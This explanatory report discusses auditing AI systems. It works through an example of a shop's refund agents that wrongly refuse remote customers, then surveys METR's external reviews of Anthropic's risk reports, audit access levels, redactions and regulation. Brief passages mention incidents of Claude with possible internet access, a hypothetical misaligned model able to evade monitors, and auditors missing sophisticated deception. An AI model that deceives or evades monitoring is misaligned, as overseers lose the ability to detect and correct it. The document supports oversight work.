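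An outside review can help before the reviewer sees any records, because the company has to collect them and may find some it had overlooked. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search should have included. Anthropic came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

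For step 6, the auditor adds up what happened to everyone. Suppose all customers whose cases close too early write again, but half of them do so after the 14 days have passed:

| Customers | Valid claims | Cases closed too early | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cities | 8,000 | 400 | 200 (2.5%) |
| In remote areas | 2,000 | 1,200 | 600 (30%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,600 | 800 (8%) |

Customers in remote areas are twelve times as likely to lose their refund, although none of the agents' rules mentions where customers live. A fairness test of the refund agent would find that it treats customers with the same dates the same way. The inequality comes from the courier, which takes longer to answer questions about remote deliveries.

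### Noticing when an assumption stops being true

An audit can go out of date within a month. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015), Leveson proposed that organisations monitor the assumptions on which a system's safety depends. Her indicators show when one of these assumptions has failed or is weakening. They are specific to each system, unlike the general warning signs many companies use, such as a maintenance backlog. The organisation also plans how to keep each assumption true and what to do if it fails.

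The repaired shop depends on the courier answering within seven days. The shop can encourage this by writing a penalty for late answers into the contract. It can also prepare for missed deadlines by letting staff pay small refunds without confirmation. The indicator to track is the share of answers that take longer than seven days, with a set level at which somebody has to act.

Too many indicators produce too many false alarms. With 30 assumptions, weekly checks and a 1% chance of a false alarm per check, the shop gets about 16 a year. With 500 assumptions it gets 260, and staff will probably stop reading them. Requiring two warnings in a row would reduce the 260 to about three if the false alarms are independent, but real warnings would come a week later.

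Brundage and colleagues apply a similar idea to the audit itself. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They would combine automatic monitoring of things that change quickly, such as settings, with occasional deeper reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions.

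Indicators can only cover assumptions that somebody thought to list, so step 8 starts from the harm. The shop should open a review when staff reverse a refusal, even if every agent followed its rules. It should also review near misses. In the example, 800 customers a year write again just in time and get their money, and the shop counts them as successes. Reviewing a few of these cases would reveal the same problem as the 800 refusals. The reviewer can use the questions from CAST about why each action seemed reasonable.

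### How much access do auditors get?

As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as ordinary users. They mostly tested models once, and seldom looked at how companies made decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, with very uncertain estimates of cost:

| Level of assurance | Length | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
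|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
| Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they did not sample |
| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of cheating |

The furniture shop would not pay for any of these. If an average refund is $60, the wrong refusals are worth $48,000 a year. For a frontier developer, the cost is small compared with its other spending. The levels mainly describe how well an audit can detect a company's mistakes or deception, and interaction failures can happen without either. But steps 5 to 7 need internal logs and interviews, which auditors would mostly get at the moderate level and above. Some of the proposal's contributors work for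 organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the idea.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the best recent examples of outsiders testing a claim about a whole system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The argument combines eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

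An auditor of such an argument has to check whether each claim is plausible and how the claims fit together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden flaw, and a 10% chance that the company's monitoring would miss it. If these are independent, the chance of an undetected flaw is 0.5%. But if the flaw also makes the model good at evading monitors, the chance could be close to 5%.

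Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In the terms of step 7, the conclusion that risk is low depends on the assumption that capabilities are limited, which Anthropic is working to make false by building more capable models. Capability is therefore the obvious indicator to watch.

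This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from the public evidence.

METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

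METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings. That is a fair compromise for readers who trust METR, but other researchers cannot check its reasoning.

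In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that auditors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, says that publishing evidence lets companies learn from one another, brings in outside scientists, and helps people tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Company secrets limit what auditors can publish about frontier models, but they are much less of an obstacle for interaction failures like the shop's. The shop could publish the table of assumptions without revealing how the agents' models work.

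### What counts as passing?

More fundamentally, Cotra objects that it is too early to talk of auditing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions, as scientists do, than verify companies' claims.

METR's experience supports her. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If a careful evaluator with extensive access can say only that the models may have crossed a threshold, the threshold is not a clear pass mark. An audit can still improve an argument without a clear pass mark. In May, METR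 (2026) had found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The objection is weaker for ordinary products. When the law or a contract already defines a harm, an auditor can recognise it without a new science. For example, the furniture shop promised a refund to everyone who reports damage within 14 days, so an auditor can count how often it kept that promise.

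Laws and standards in late 2026 rarely ask for this kind of count. Carlucci and colleagues found no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers the organisation's procedures, not whether particular agents work safely together. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, but not to hire an outside auditor. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models calls for independent evaluators in many cases. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

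New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and has enforced the rule since July 2023. The audit must take place no more than a year before an employer uses the tool, and must report selection rates for different groups. But the rule applies to each tool separately, so the two hiring filters described earlier could both pass.

### Systems that belong to several companies

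An auditor hired by one company can ask other companies for information but cannot make them answer. The shop's courier and two suppliers all want its business, so the shop can require access to their logs, notice of changes and joint tests in their contracts.

It does not work for competitors. METR came closest to a joint assessment in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot on the risks from AI agents that each company used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the results. The pilot did not cover interactions between different companies' agents.

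Pricing programs are the hardest case. An auditor needs to run two sellers' programs together to find out whether they keep each other's prices high. The sellers have no reason to allow this, and sharing their pricing methods with each other could break competition law. A competition authority could demand both programs and test them in private. US financial regulators already have a similar tool, a database that combines different firms' share orders, but no authority routinely collects such records for AI agents.
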